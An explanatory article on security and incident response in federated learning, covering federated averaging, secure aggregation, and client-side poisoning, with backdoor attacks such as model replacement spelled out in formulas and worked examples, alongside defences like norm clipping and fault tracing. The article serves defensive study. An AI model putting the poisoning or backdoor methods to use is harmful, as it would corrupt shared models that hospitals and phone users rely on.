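# Red-teaming and incident response for federated learning when the weakness lies in the clients

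## What is federated learning, and what do red-teaming and incident response mean for it?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. In ordinary training, an organisation first gathers the data on its own computers. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the copy. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. Hospitals and drug companies have since adopted it because law or commercial secrecy keeps them from pooling their records.

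The clients are the participants, which may be phones or organisations. The server is the central party that selects clients, combines what they send and distributes the shared model. The operator is the organisation that runs the server and is responsible for the model.

### One round on a phone keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses a small neural network to suggest the next word as a person types. The best training data for this network is what people really type, which includes passwords and private messages. For years, Google therefore trained the network on the phones themselves, in repeated cycles called rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how a round worked.

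The server began each round by selecting phones. A phone contacted the server only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as home wi-fi, so that training would not drain the battery or the data allowance. Tens of thousands of phones might check in during one time window. The server picked a few hundred at random and told the others when to try again. Between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out during a round, so the server typically picked 130% of the number it needed. Later rounds were much larger. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) required at least 6,500 phones a round. Google separated the phones into populations by language and country, and estimated that each population had between 0.8 million and 16.6 million devices.

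Each selected phone then downloaded the current shared model and a plan, which set out the stored examples to use and the number of passes to make over them. To train the model locally, the program on the phone compared the model's guess for the next word with the word the person had typed, and adjusted the model's internal numbers (its parameters) slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After many such adjustments, the program calculated how much each parameter differed from its value in the downloaded model. The phone uploaded these differences, which together are called the update, but did not upload the text.

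In the last step, the server added up the updates as they arrived, ignored late ones and changed the shared model by their average. If too few phones reported in time, it abandoned the round and left the model unchanged. An early Gboard network with about 1.4 million parameters took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each to train, spread over five days and 1.5 million users. Its first suggestion was right 16.4% of the time, against 13.0% for the older statistical model. Half-trained versions never made suggestions to users, and Google tested the finished model in live experiments before releasing it.

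### The arithmetic of federated averaging

The standard rule for the last step is federated averaging, or FedAvg. All fourteen software platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* offer it, and for five of them the comparison lists no other rule. In terms of updates it reads:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

- wₜ is the full list of the shared model's parameters at the start of round t, and wₜ₊₁ the list at its end.
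- k stands for one client, and Σₖ means a sum over all the clients whose updates arrive in that round.
- nₖ is the number of training examples client k used, and n is the total over those clients, so the fractions nₖ / n add up to 1.
- Δₖ is client k's update: its parameters after local training, minus wₜ.

The client produces Δₖ by repeating the step w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b). Here ℓ(w; b) is the model's error on a small batch b of local examples, ∇ℓ is the gradient (the direction in which that error grows fastest), and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

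In a simple example, three clients train a model with a single parameter, which starts at 2.0. Client A trains on 10 examples and ends at 2.6, an update of +0.6. Client B trains on 30 examples and ends at 1.8, an update of −0.2. Client C trains on 60 examples and ends at 2.1, an update of +0.1. Each update is weighted by the client's share of the 100 examples, so A's update has a weight of only 0.1 even though it is the largest, while B's has 0.3 and C's has 0.6. The combined change is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which moves the parameter to 2.06.

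Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks often doesn't produce a useful network. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it made a clearly smaller error on the full training set than either network alone. This is why all clients download the same model at the start of every round.

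### Data that differ from client to client

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same source. If all the sentences typed on all phones were shuffled and dealt out at random, each phone would hold a representative sample of the whole. Real phones each hold one person's writing, so their data are non-IID, which McMahan and colleagues define as the case where the error on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error over everyone's. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences between clients into labels, features and quantity. Among hospitals, for example, one might treat more rare tumours (labels), another might use a different scanner (features), and a third might have ten times as many patients (quantity).

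Honest updates can disagree, as those of clients A and B did above, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. A phone whose owner writes in a rare dialect will send an unusual update, and so may a phone whose owner wants to corrupt the model. The mix of clients also changes over the day. Bonawitz and colleagues saw a fourfold daily swing in the number of participating devices in a mostly American population, because people charge their phones at night. An operator has to know how much variation is normal before it can call anything suspicious.

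### What secure aggregation shows and hides

An update can reveal something about the data behind it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any individual update. In outline, pairs of clients agree on secret random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts, so that the numbers cancel in the total. In the example above, each client would multiply its update by its number of examples, giving 6, −6 and 6, and mask the result. The server would learn only the total of 6 and the example count of 100, and would divide the total by the count to get the same 0.06. It could not see that client B's update had the opposite sign from the others, and it could not see a malicious update either.

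The computation needed for secure aggregation grows with the square of the number of clients, which limited each secure sum to hundreds of phones in Bonawitz and colleagues' system. The server ran the protocol in separate groups, then added the group totals without it. Secure aggregation is also less common than the research literature might suggest. Xu and colleagues used it for two of the more than twenty Gboard models they trained, and Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they examined don't use it.

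Google has since put a different design into production for Gboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes phones that upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents the operator cannot read. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process its data. For a Japanese model, the older on-device rounds had drawn on 8.5 million phones in 38 days, while the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. Phones no longer send updates that could be doctored, but they can still upload doctored data, and Google still can't inspect what they upload.

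### Phones and institutions

Federations of phones differ from federations of hospitals in nearly everything that matters to an investigator. The two settings are usually called cross-device and cross-silo, names that go back to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Typically a million or more | Typically 2 to 100 |
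| Who owns the machines | Members of the public | The participating organisations |
| How long a client stays | One round, or a handful | Usually the whole of training |
| Does the server know who the client is? | No lasting identifier | Yes, by name |
| What binds the client | Consent, which the user can withdraw | A contract or similar agreement |

These tendencies have exceptions. Avent and colleagues expected a phone to take part in a training task only once, but Daly and colleagues report an English-language Gboard run in which a single phone could have contributed to up to eight of 5,000 rounds.

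Gboard remains the best-documented cross-device case. Apple also built a federated system for consumer devices, which led to models for its QuickType keyboard and Siri's personalised speech recognition. Federations between organisations came later, and *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2023), from CDEI, a British government centre for data ethics, could still cite only limited examples of them.

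The Cancer AI Alliance now joins four American cancer centres whose records cover over a million patients. Dana-Farber, one of the four, credits a shared "technical, legal and governance structure" for making the platform possible, and Fred Hutch (2026), another member, says the centres are testing it on eight pilot projects. In the project Fred Hutch describes in most detail, each centre trains the model on roughly 70% of its de-identified data, returns the parameters for merging, and tests the merged model on the remaining 30%. In the drug industry, five companies jointly trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structure, on their proprietary data. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* covered the partnership in October 2025, and *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, by Apheris, the company that announced it,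 puts the training time at under ten weeks. Banking is less far along. The payments network Swift ran a federated fraud-detection trial with banks including ANZ and BNY, but Finextra reports that the model was trained on ten million artificial transactions, with no real customer payments involved. The result was still encouraging, as the model caught twice as many known frauds as one built on a single bank's data.

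Researchers use "cohort" in different senses. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (Charles, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the clients that the server samples in one round, as Google's engineers still do. *Auxo* (2022) uses it for a group of clients with similar data, for which the system trains a separate model. From here on, "round sample" means the clients selected for one round, and "cohort" means a group of clients that share a trait, such as a phone model, a software build, an owner, a region or a data supplier. A faulty software build affects a cohort, whose members may appear in hundreds of round samples.

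### Red-teaming and incident response

Red-teaming is an authorised attack to find a system's weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. In a federation, the red team often plays the clients. It corrupts training examples or alters updates (poisoning), then measures whether the shared model gets worse in general or learns a planted error on chosen inputs (a backdoor). It can also play a curious server or participant and try to recover private data. CDEI reports that judges in the British and American governments' prize challenges on privacy-preserving federated learning weighed red-teaming results alongside the entrants' code, reports and measured performance. A company can authorise attacks on its own network, but a federation can include devices that belong to other people. Google, for example, can permit an attack on its own server but not on its users' phones.

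Incident response means preparing for a failure or attack, detecting it, containing the damage, repairing the system and learning from what happened. Public bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidance on it. Suppose a keyboard begins to suggest an insult after a certain surname. An operator that has prepared will have saved copies of earlier models and a list of people to call. Detection means noticing the suggestion and establishing that the model, not another part of the app, produces it. To contain the problem, the operator stops the training rounds and withdraws the model from phones. Repair might mean going back to a copy saved before the fault, and learning might mean adding a test that would have caught it. Incidents can also happen without an attacker. For example, Bonawitz and colleagues found from aggregate statistics on device health that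 phones were training when they shouldn't and that far more were dropping out than expected.

Both red-teaming and incident response are difficult because the operator is responsible for a model whose training data and training machines it does not control. If a model trained on a central dataset is poisoned, an investigator can open the dataset, look for the bad records, delete them and retrain. In a phone federation, those records are on other people's devices, where the app may already have deleted them as out of date, and the server may have received only a sum of the updates. Google's 2019 system wrote nothing about a round to permanent storage until it had combined the updates, so that nobody could steal a log of individual phones' contributions. An investigator would have had no such log to search either. Fixing the client software is also slow, since some phones ran versions many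 months old. The system's engineers wrote that much of its activity took place on "devices that we neither control nor have access to". A hospital federation is easier in one respect, because the operator knows whom to call and may have a contract that obliges them to help, but the hospital's own staff still have to open the records.

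## Why can the weakness lie in the clients when the server is sound?

A federated server can run correct code on well-protected machines and still produce a bad model, because it builds the model from numbers that other people's machines send, which may be wrong. Some wrong numbers come from attackers. Others come from software bugs or transmission errors, and some updates only look wrong because a client's data differ from everyone else's, as *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out. Computer scientists use "Byzantine" for a participant that may send anything, whatever the reason.

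### Training happens out of the server's sight

Google's engineers could deploy a training plan only if it came from peer-reviewed code and passed its tests on every software version it was meant to support. Bonawitz and colleagues describe running these tests in emulators and on substitute data, such as text from Wikipedia. The tests could show that the plan worked, but not that a particular phone had carried it out faithfully or that a person had typed the words stored on the phone.

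According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), an attacker who takes over one client can change the training examples and their labels, the number of passes over them, the learning rate and the finished parameters. The attacker can also change tactics from round to round. In every case the server receives a list of numbers of the expected length. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the opportunities for attack to the server's limited view of local data and training.

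Attestation, a technical check that a message comes from a genuine device running the genuine app, closes part of this gap by making fake clients harder to enrol. Google used Android's version because it works without identifying the user. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that it would not stop a content farm from steering the model with ordinary, uncompromised phones. Intel's OpenFL, a platform that Daly and colleagues describe, can also run the training inside a protected area of the client's processor, so that the server can verify which code produced an update. Verifying the code does not check the training data, so the program will still learn from a scan that a radiologist has labelled wrongly.

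### Averaging passes a client's influence on

Suppose that n clients have equal weight in a round. The server adds up their updates, divides by n and multiplies the result by a server learning rate η, which sets how far the shared model moves. (The same letter stood for a client's own learning rate earlier; from here on it means the server's.)

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η / n) Σₖ Δₖ

With η = 1 this is the plain average. Now let an attacker control client m and want the next shared model to be X. Putting X in place of wₜ₊₁ and solving for the attacker's update gives:

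Δₘ = (n / η)(X − wₜ) − Σₖ≠ₘ Δₖ

The first term is the change the attacker wants, scaled up by n/η so that it survives the division. The second term cancels the honest updates. An attacker who could see those updates could therefore land on any chosen model in a single round, and *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* gives a one-line proof that this holds for every rule that takes a weighted sum. Attackers usually can't see the other updates, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues noticed that late in training this hardly matters. As the model settles, the honest updates increasingly cancel each other out, so the attacker can drop the second term:

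Δₘ ≈ (n / η)(X − wₜ)

They named the attack model replacement. (Their n counts the whole federation, including clients outside the round, and they adjust η to match.)

In an example with ten clients and η = 1, the model has a single parameter, currently 2.0. Nine honest clients send updates between −0.2 and +0.2 that add up to +0.1. The tenth client is an attacker who wants the parameter at 5.0, a change of +3. If the attacker sends +3, the average change is 3.1 / 10 = 0.31, and the parameter reaches only 2.31. If the attacker sends 10 × 3 = +30, the average change is 30.1 / 10 = 3.01, and the parameter reaches 5.01.

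When the server weights clients by their number of examples, *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the factor by which an attacker must multiply its update as the total number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's own number. A client with 10 of 100 examples must multiply its update by 10, and a client with 60 of them by only 1.67. In federated averaging, each client reports its own number of examples, so a client that exaggerates it gains weight without sending a larger update.

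Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried model replacement on an image classifier and a next-word predictor. One malicious client in one round immediately raised accuracy on the planted task to almost 100%, with no loss on the main task. Corrupting the training data without scaling the update failed in the same one-round test. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes the method as highly effective but less realistic in practice than slow poisoning over many rounds. One difficulty is the size of the attacker's update, which in the example is +30, or 150 times the size of the largest honest update.

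Norm clipping exploits that difference. The server sets a limit τ and shrinks any longer update to that length without changing its direction:

Δₖ → Δₖ × min(1, τ / ‖Δₖ‖)

Here ‖Δₖ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Clipping limits each update to length τ, and averaging multiplies it by η/n, so a single client can move the shared model by at most ητ/n in a round. With τ = 0.3 in the example, the honest updates pass unchanged and the attacker's +30 shrinks to +0.3. The parameter moves to 2.04, and the attacker contributes 0.03 of that movement. At this rate, the attacker would need 100 rounds to shift the parameter by 3, even if the honest clients never pushed it back.

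*Armadillo* (2025) calls norm clipping a pragmatic first line of defence that more sophisticated attacks can evade. Clipping limits the size of an update but not its direction, so an attacker who knows the limit, τ, can look for a backdoor update that stays within it. In the differentially private training that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested, the server sent the limit to every client. The limit also applies to each client separately, so an attacker who controls more clients has more influence on the model.

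### Secure aggregation removes evidence

Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates, so it can't clip (shorten) an individual update that is too large. If it asks clients to clip their own updates, a malicious client can skip the step. Some newer protocols therefore add a cryptographic check that each hidden update is within the size limit, and *VeilFL* (2026) builds on one of these. The check enforces the limit but leaves everything else about the update hidden.

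In the ten-client example, secure aggregation would show the server only the total, 30.1. An operator that had seen totals near zero for weeks would know that something was wrong, but not whether one attacker had sent +30 or a bad software release had made all ten clients send about +3. Bagdasaryan and colleagues go further, writing that secure aggregation leaves no way to detect a malicious model in the sum or to find out who sent it. They are right about the sender, at least for the basic protocol. The attack itself may still be noticed, but only if it pushes the total outside its normal variation.

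Google's 2019 system summed updates in separate groups, so an unusual group total could narrow the search to hundreds of phones. But those phones had no lasting identifiers, and the operator could not follow them into the next round. *FedAttr* (2026) treats tracing individual clients from such group sums as a research problem.

This loss of evidence is part of the design, because individual updates can leak private data. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* that strong privacy protection may unintentionally make harmful manipulation harder to detect. In Google's newer system of encrypted uploads, the operator can still see which uploads go into which round. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding this too so that they can prove a stronger privacy guarantee, but an investigator could then no longer trace a bad round to the uploads behind it.

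### Clients with a shared cause fail together

Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a statistic less sensitive to extreme values. The coordinate-wise median, for example, takes the middle value for each parameter, so a +30 among nine small numbers has little effect. Their guarantees hold even when faulty clients work together, provided those clients stay below a certain fraction of the total, which for the median can be at most half. The assumption that clients fail independently usually enters earlier, when an operator estimates how many could be faulty at once.

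Suppose each of 100 clients has a 1% chance of sending corrupted updates after a software release. The expected number of faulty clients is one, whether or not the faults share a cause. If the faults are independent, the chance that 50 or more clients are faulty at once is negligible, so a server that takes the median of the updates is safe. If the only possible cause is a bug in an app build that every client runs, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are faulty and the median is corrupted too.

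Firmware, like an app build, can give many clients the same weakness. So can a labelling company that works for several hospitals and misreads an instruction, or an administrator whose stolen password opens the machines at a dozen sites. Google's phones could share a fault through their training software. Some phones ran old versions, so Bonawitz and colleagues generated a separate version of each training plan for them. About every three months they met an incompatible change that they could fix this way, and slightly less often one that needed a complex workaround. A mistake in one version of a plan would reach every phone with the matching software and no others.

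Faulty clients in a cohort are also hard to recognise because their errors are similar. One broken phone sends an update unlike any other, but thousands of phones with the same bug send updates that point in the same direction, as the phones of people who share a dialect would. If the cohort makes up most of the clients sampled in a round, the median falls among the faulty values and the correct updates become the outliers.

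A cohort's share of the clients sampled in a round can vary widely. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, stress that robustness guarantees apply to the clients in each round, while operators tend to think about the whole population. If 10% of all clients are faulty and the aggregation rule's guarantee fails when at least half the clients in a round are faulty, the chance of reaching that threshold in a random sample of 100 clients is below one in 10²³. In a random sample of ten, it is about 0.16% per round, which gives an 80% chance of at least one such round in 1,000 independent rounds. Maric and Abbas note that the guarantee lapses in such a round, but the model does not necessarily suffer.

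Larger samples stop helping when faulty clients join more often than healthy ones. If f of N clients are faulty, and faulty and honest clients take part with probabilities p_B and p_H, Maric and Abbas give the expected faulty share as:

f p_B / (f p_B + (N − f) p_H)

If the faulty 10% are nine times as likely to take part, the formula gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or half of the round sample, whatever its size. Maric and Abbas considered attackers who choose when to take part, but night-time charging can have the same effect with a faulty phone model sold mainly in one country. Participation in Google's older system was uneven. During the Japanese training run that Daly and colleagues describe, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, and 20.5 million of them never received any work. The system was more likely to select phones that were available more often or at unpopular hours.

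In *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure*, Behfar and Mortier (2026) tested what happens when clients disappear together. They trained an image classifier across ten simulated clients, then made clients unavailable either at random or in groups whose availability was correlated in records from real phones. Random failures removed scattered classes of image, while correlated failures removed whole groups of classes. When they linked even weakly correlated clients, all ten disappeared at once. They name shared wi-fi, power supplies and sleeping hours as everyday causes, and note that time zones can remove the data for particular languages in the same way.

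The accuracy figures from this experiment need careful reading because Behfar and Mortier left out any class that no active client held, instead of counting it as an error. With one class per client, the reported accuracy was 73.5% when all ten clients were active and 85% in a run where only one was.

### Harm without an attacker

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues warned in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that a bug in how clients prepare their data could drastically alter training. Bugs are common in federated learning software. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bugs in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) catalogued 1,119 in 17 frameworks. But a federation can also fail a group of its members when every client is honest and the software works as designed.

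In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to recognise abnormal behaviour in connected devices. Eight of their ten simulated clients held data from industrial sensors and general computer systems, and the other two held records from medical devices. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on the pooled data. Both models classified a record as abnormal if its score reached 0.5.

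| | Pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of anomalies caught), all devices | 0.993 | 0.530 |
| Recall, industrial and general devices | 0.992 | 0.917 |
| Recall, medical devices | 0.995 | 0.290 |
| Anomalies missed | 101 | 7,246 |
| False alarms | 484 | 14 |
| AUC, all devices | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Of the 7,246 anomalies that the federated model missed, 6,753 were medical. The AUC, a standard overall score for such models, did not reflect this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If every anomaly scored 0.4 and every normal record 0.1, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but recall would be zero because no anomaly would reach the 0.5 threshold. Similarly, federated training left the order of the medical records' scores largely intact but pushed most of the medical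 anomalies below the threshold.

Combining the devices in one overall AUC hid the problem further. The federated model's AUC was 0.940 on medical devices alone. The test set had only about 490 normal medical records, so just 4% of the pairs behind the overall AUC compare a medical anomaly with a normal medical record. Recall for each cohort, measured at the threshold in use, would have shown the failure immediately.

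It is more certain that medical recall dropped than how far it dropped. About 95% of the medical test records were abnormal, and a model that called every record abnormal would have had perfect recall. The published figures imply that the pooled-data model nearly did this, raising false alarms on almost nine in ten normal medical records. The federated training was also unstable. Overall recall stayed above 0.99 for the first four rounds, and medical recall fell to 0.003 in round 19 before reaching 0.290 in round 20, when training stopped. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues then raised medical recall to 0.990 by rescaling the model's scores without retraining it, but the published figures imply that the rescaled model raised false alarms on almost four in five normal medical records.

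### Clients that act in their own interest

Some clients want more from the federation than they contribute, though they don't intend to damage the model. The simplest case is the free-rider, which receives the shared model without doing real training. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Pravija Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists free-riders among the threats to a model's performance.

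*FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) describes a more aggressive strategy for members of a business consortium, who may be both partners and competitors. The malicious client sends corrupted updates but keeps a separate private model, so it doesn't have to use the shared model it damaged, as an ordinary saboteur would. Because it knows what corruption it added, it can partly correct for it when the new shared model arrives, and it combines the result with what it has learned from its own data. The paper reports that the private model consistently beat the shared one, but this is a weak test because the attacker had damaged the shared model. A rational member would cheat only if the private model also beat the one that honest cooperation would have produced.

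Clients can also game the way a federation measures their contribution. Suppose a consortium pays each hospital according to how much its updates improve the model's score on a public test set. A hospital could tune its updates to that test set, raising the score while making the model worse for real patients. Kim and colleagues measure how vulnerable a set of rules is to gaming as the largest gain in score a client can get per unit of real quality lost. They recommend mixing public tests with private ones and auditing some of the clients. Their simulations and small image-classification experiment show how gaming could work, but not how often it happens in real consortia.

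### Telling a client fault from a server fault

A failure that appears on the clients may have started at the server. Whoever controls the server can change the model directly. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies servers that plant backdoors in question-answering models without using any client's data, and notes that standard secure aggregation does not stop a server from altering the final model. *Armadillo* describes another attack, in which the server sends different models to different clients to get around secure aggregation. A thief with the operator's signing key could publish an app that every phone accepts as genuine, and a bug in the aggregation code could make the server divide by the wrong number of clients. Honest clients would then produce or receive a bad model.

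An investigator can test the aggregation code by giving it made-up updates with a known average. If the code returns a different average, the fault is in the server. For a real round, the investigator can add the recorded change to the previous checkpoint and check that the result matches the next one. A match shows that the server added the change correctly, but not that the clients sent honest updates.

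The next check is whether every client received the same model. *Armadillo* has each client compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the model it downloaded, and a group of clients compares the fingerprints by majority vote. If they differ, the cause is the server or the distribution of the model.

The pattern of failures also helps to locate the fault. Google's phones logged their device model, operating system and software version, along with each step of a round. An error straight after training began pointed to the model being trained, while an error during upload pointed to the network. A server fault will often affect all cohorts from the same round onwards, whereas a client fault tends to recur in one cohort and to stop when the operator leaves that cohort out. Neither pattern is conclusive, since a malicious server could target one region. A bad app build involves both the clients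 and the operator, because the symptoms appear on the phones but the operator has to correct its release process.

When the parties blame each other, signed messages can settle part of the dispute. *TAPAS* (2026) uses two servers and guards against a server that falsely accuses a client to exclude it. A server that reports a fault has to produce the client's signed message. If it can't, or if the message agrees with the one the other server holds, the accusing server is at fault. If the client signed two contradictory messages, the client is at fault. A valid signature shows which key signed an update, but not whether someone had stolen the key or whether the data behind the update were true.

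## How many clients must an attacker control?

Papers on poisoning differ by a factor of thousands in the share of clients they assume an attacker controls. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a defence for any malicious share below half. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), which deals with backdoors, allows the attacker up to 8 of 20 clients. *FIDELIS* (2025) tests shares from 5% to 45%, *XFED* (2026) goes up to 30% in a simulated population of 10,000 devices, and *OptiGradTrust* (2025) describes up to 30% as a "realistic threat model". *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit for consumer devices much lower, at 0.1% if the attacker corrupts data and 0.01% if the attacker alters updates.

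Papers that aim to be realistic also disagree about what share of clients an attacker could control. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) counts anything under 20% as realistic and assumes at most 10%. Chen and colleagues criticise attacks that need 20% to 50% of clients, but their own tests use 1% to 10%, which is 10 to 1,000 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits.

Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. A designer looking for the breaking point of a majority-based defence has good reason to test attacker shares close to half. An operator can learn from a result at 45% how much the defence can withstand, but not whether an attacker could control 45% of the clients.

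### The 2021 argument for small fractions

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, first set out what a threat model (a description of the attacker) has to specify:

- **Objective.** The attacker may want to disrupt the service or to slip particular errors past it. The errors may affect most inputs or a chosen few, and the attacker may want one specific wrong answer or be content with any.
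- **Knowledge.** The attacker may or may not be able to read the current shared model, and may see every client's data or only the data on compromised clients.
- **Capability.** The attacker may be able to alter updates directly or only to change the training data, and may act repeatedly during training or only once before it starts.

They limited their study to untargeted attacks by someone who sees only the compromised clients' data. These attacks differed in whether the attacker alters updates or data, whether the attacker can read the model, and whether the attacker acts repeatedly or once. They thought only two of the eight combinations were practical.

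They reasoned that anyone who can alter updates has broken into the device and can read the model there, so no attacker can alter updates without also being able to see the model. They also argued that an attacker who can read the model has no reason to settle for poisoning data, or for acting only once, when a stronger attack is available, and that one who cannot read it has nothing to adapt to and so has little reason to change the poisoned data from round to round.

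In one of the two remaining threat models, the attacker corrupts the data once, before training, without seeing the model. This doesn't require breaking into the training software, so Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed the attacker up to 0.1% of clients. In the other, the attacker breaks into devices, reads the model whenever the server selects one of them, and alters the update each time. They allowed this attacker up to 0.01%.

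The paper uses Gboard, which has about a billion installations, to show why larger shares are implausible. Controlling 25% of its clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. Even the paper's own limits imply large operations at that scale, since 0.1% of clients is a million phones and 0.01% is 100,000. The limits come from earlier surveys and discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop, not from a count of compromised clients in a working federation.

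### What these fractions did to accuracy

Shejwalkar and colleagues then attacked simulated federations that used plain averaging. FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters, CIFAR10 of small photographs in ten categories, and Purchase of shopping records in 100 categories. The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies:

| | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
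|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging "highly robust" on this evidence. The results count against earlier papers' claim that a single malicious client could stop training from converging, and the phrase also fits the data poisoning figures. But it is hard to reconcile with the FEMNIST result, where an attacker controlling one client in 10,000 raises the share of misread characters from 16.6% to 26.6%. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves argue that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company with competitors.

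The ten-point figure is uncertain. The same paper's introduction gives FEMNIST losses of 10 points for model poisoning and 2 for data poisoning, but its results section gives about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning. The 0.01% figure also cannot describe a fixed set of compromised devices in the CIFAR10 federation, because 0.01% of its 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

The accuracy metric also favours the defender, because it is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. If an attacker ruined the model in round 400, the reported accuracy would still be the model's best from the first 399 rounds. This is fair for an operator that tests every checkpoint and releases the best one, but too generous for one that releases the model from the last round.

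Simple defences gave much stronger results. With norm clipping, or with either of two rules that filter out unusual updates, no attack within the practical limits lowered accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three datasets. When attackers controlled 1% of clients, ten to a hundred times those limits, the loss stayed below one point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients altering their updates, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm clipping and did not fall with the filtering rules. Clipping takes about as much computation as plain averaging. On FEMNIST and CIFAR10, even a cap on examples per client as loose as 1,000 times the average made the effect of data poisoning by 1% of clients negligible without clipping.

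The case that federated learning is "highly robust" is therefore good for a federation that clips updates and weak for one that only averages them, and it covers only untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted one against plain averaging with a single client in a single round. The 0.1% and 0.01% results are therefore not grounds for an operator to dismiss backdoors.

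### How often the server selects an attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to the random selection of clients, because many rounds include no attacker. If a share M of a large population is compromised and the server selects n clients at random, the chance of at least one attacker in the round is:

1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

| Clients per round | 0.1% compromised | 0.01% compromised |
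|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 6,500 | over 99% | 48% |

The first row matches the FEMNIST experiment. The experiments on the other two datasets used only 25 clients per round. The last row uses the minimum number of clients per round that Xu and colleagues reported for Gboard in 2023. If attackers controlled 0.01% of clients, they could expect about 2.5 selections over the 500 rounds of FEMNIST training. With 6,500 clients per round, they could expect 325 over the same number of rounds. Random selection therefore protected the simulated federation far better than it would protect a large one that used plain averaging.

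With clipping, the size of the round matters much less. A larger round is more likely to include an attacker, but attackers still make up an average share M of it, and clipping ties their influence to that share. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of clients per round with 1% compromised, and found that larger rounds made model poisoning more damaging under plain averaging but had no noticeable effect under the defences.

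Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, object that security depends on the worst case. A single compromised client can badly damage a model trained with plain averaging if the server selects it near the end of training, when few rounds remain to undo the harm. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, the chance that the final round includes at least one of them is 0.5% when the server selects 50 clients and 48% when it selects 6,500. Testing the finished model before release, as Google did with Gboard, should catch a collapse in accuracy, but it may miss a loss of two or three points if nobody knows how accurate the model would have been without the attack.

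Chen and colleagues use selection probabilities to argue that many published attacks are unrealistic, but two of their examples need correcting. Both concern a federation of 100 clients from which the server selects ten per round. In the first, the attacker wants a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round, and Chen and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 71 compromised clients. They treat the ten selections as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice. When each client can be picked only once, 69 are enough.

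This correction is small, and the example still shows how many clients an attacker must compromise to have four of them in every round. Few attacks on plain averaging need that many per round. Compromising 36 clients is enough for a 99% probability that a round includes at least one of them, and compromising ten gives a 67% probability.

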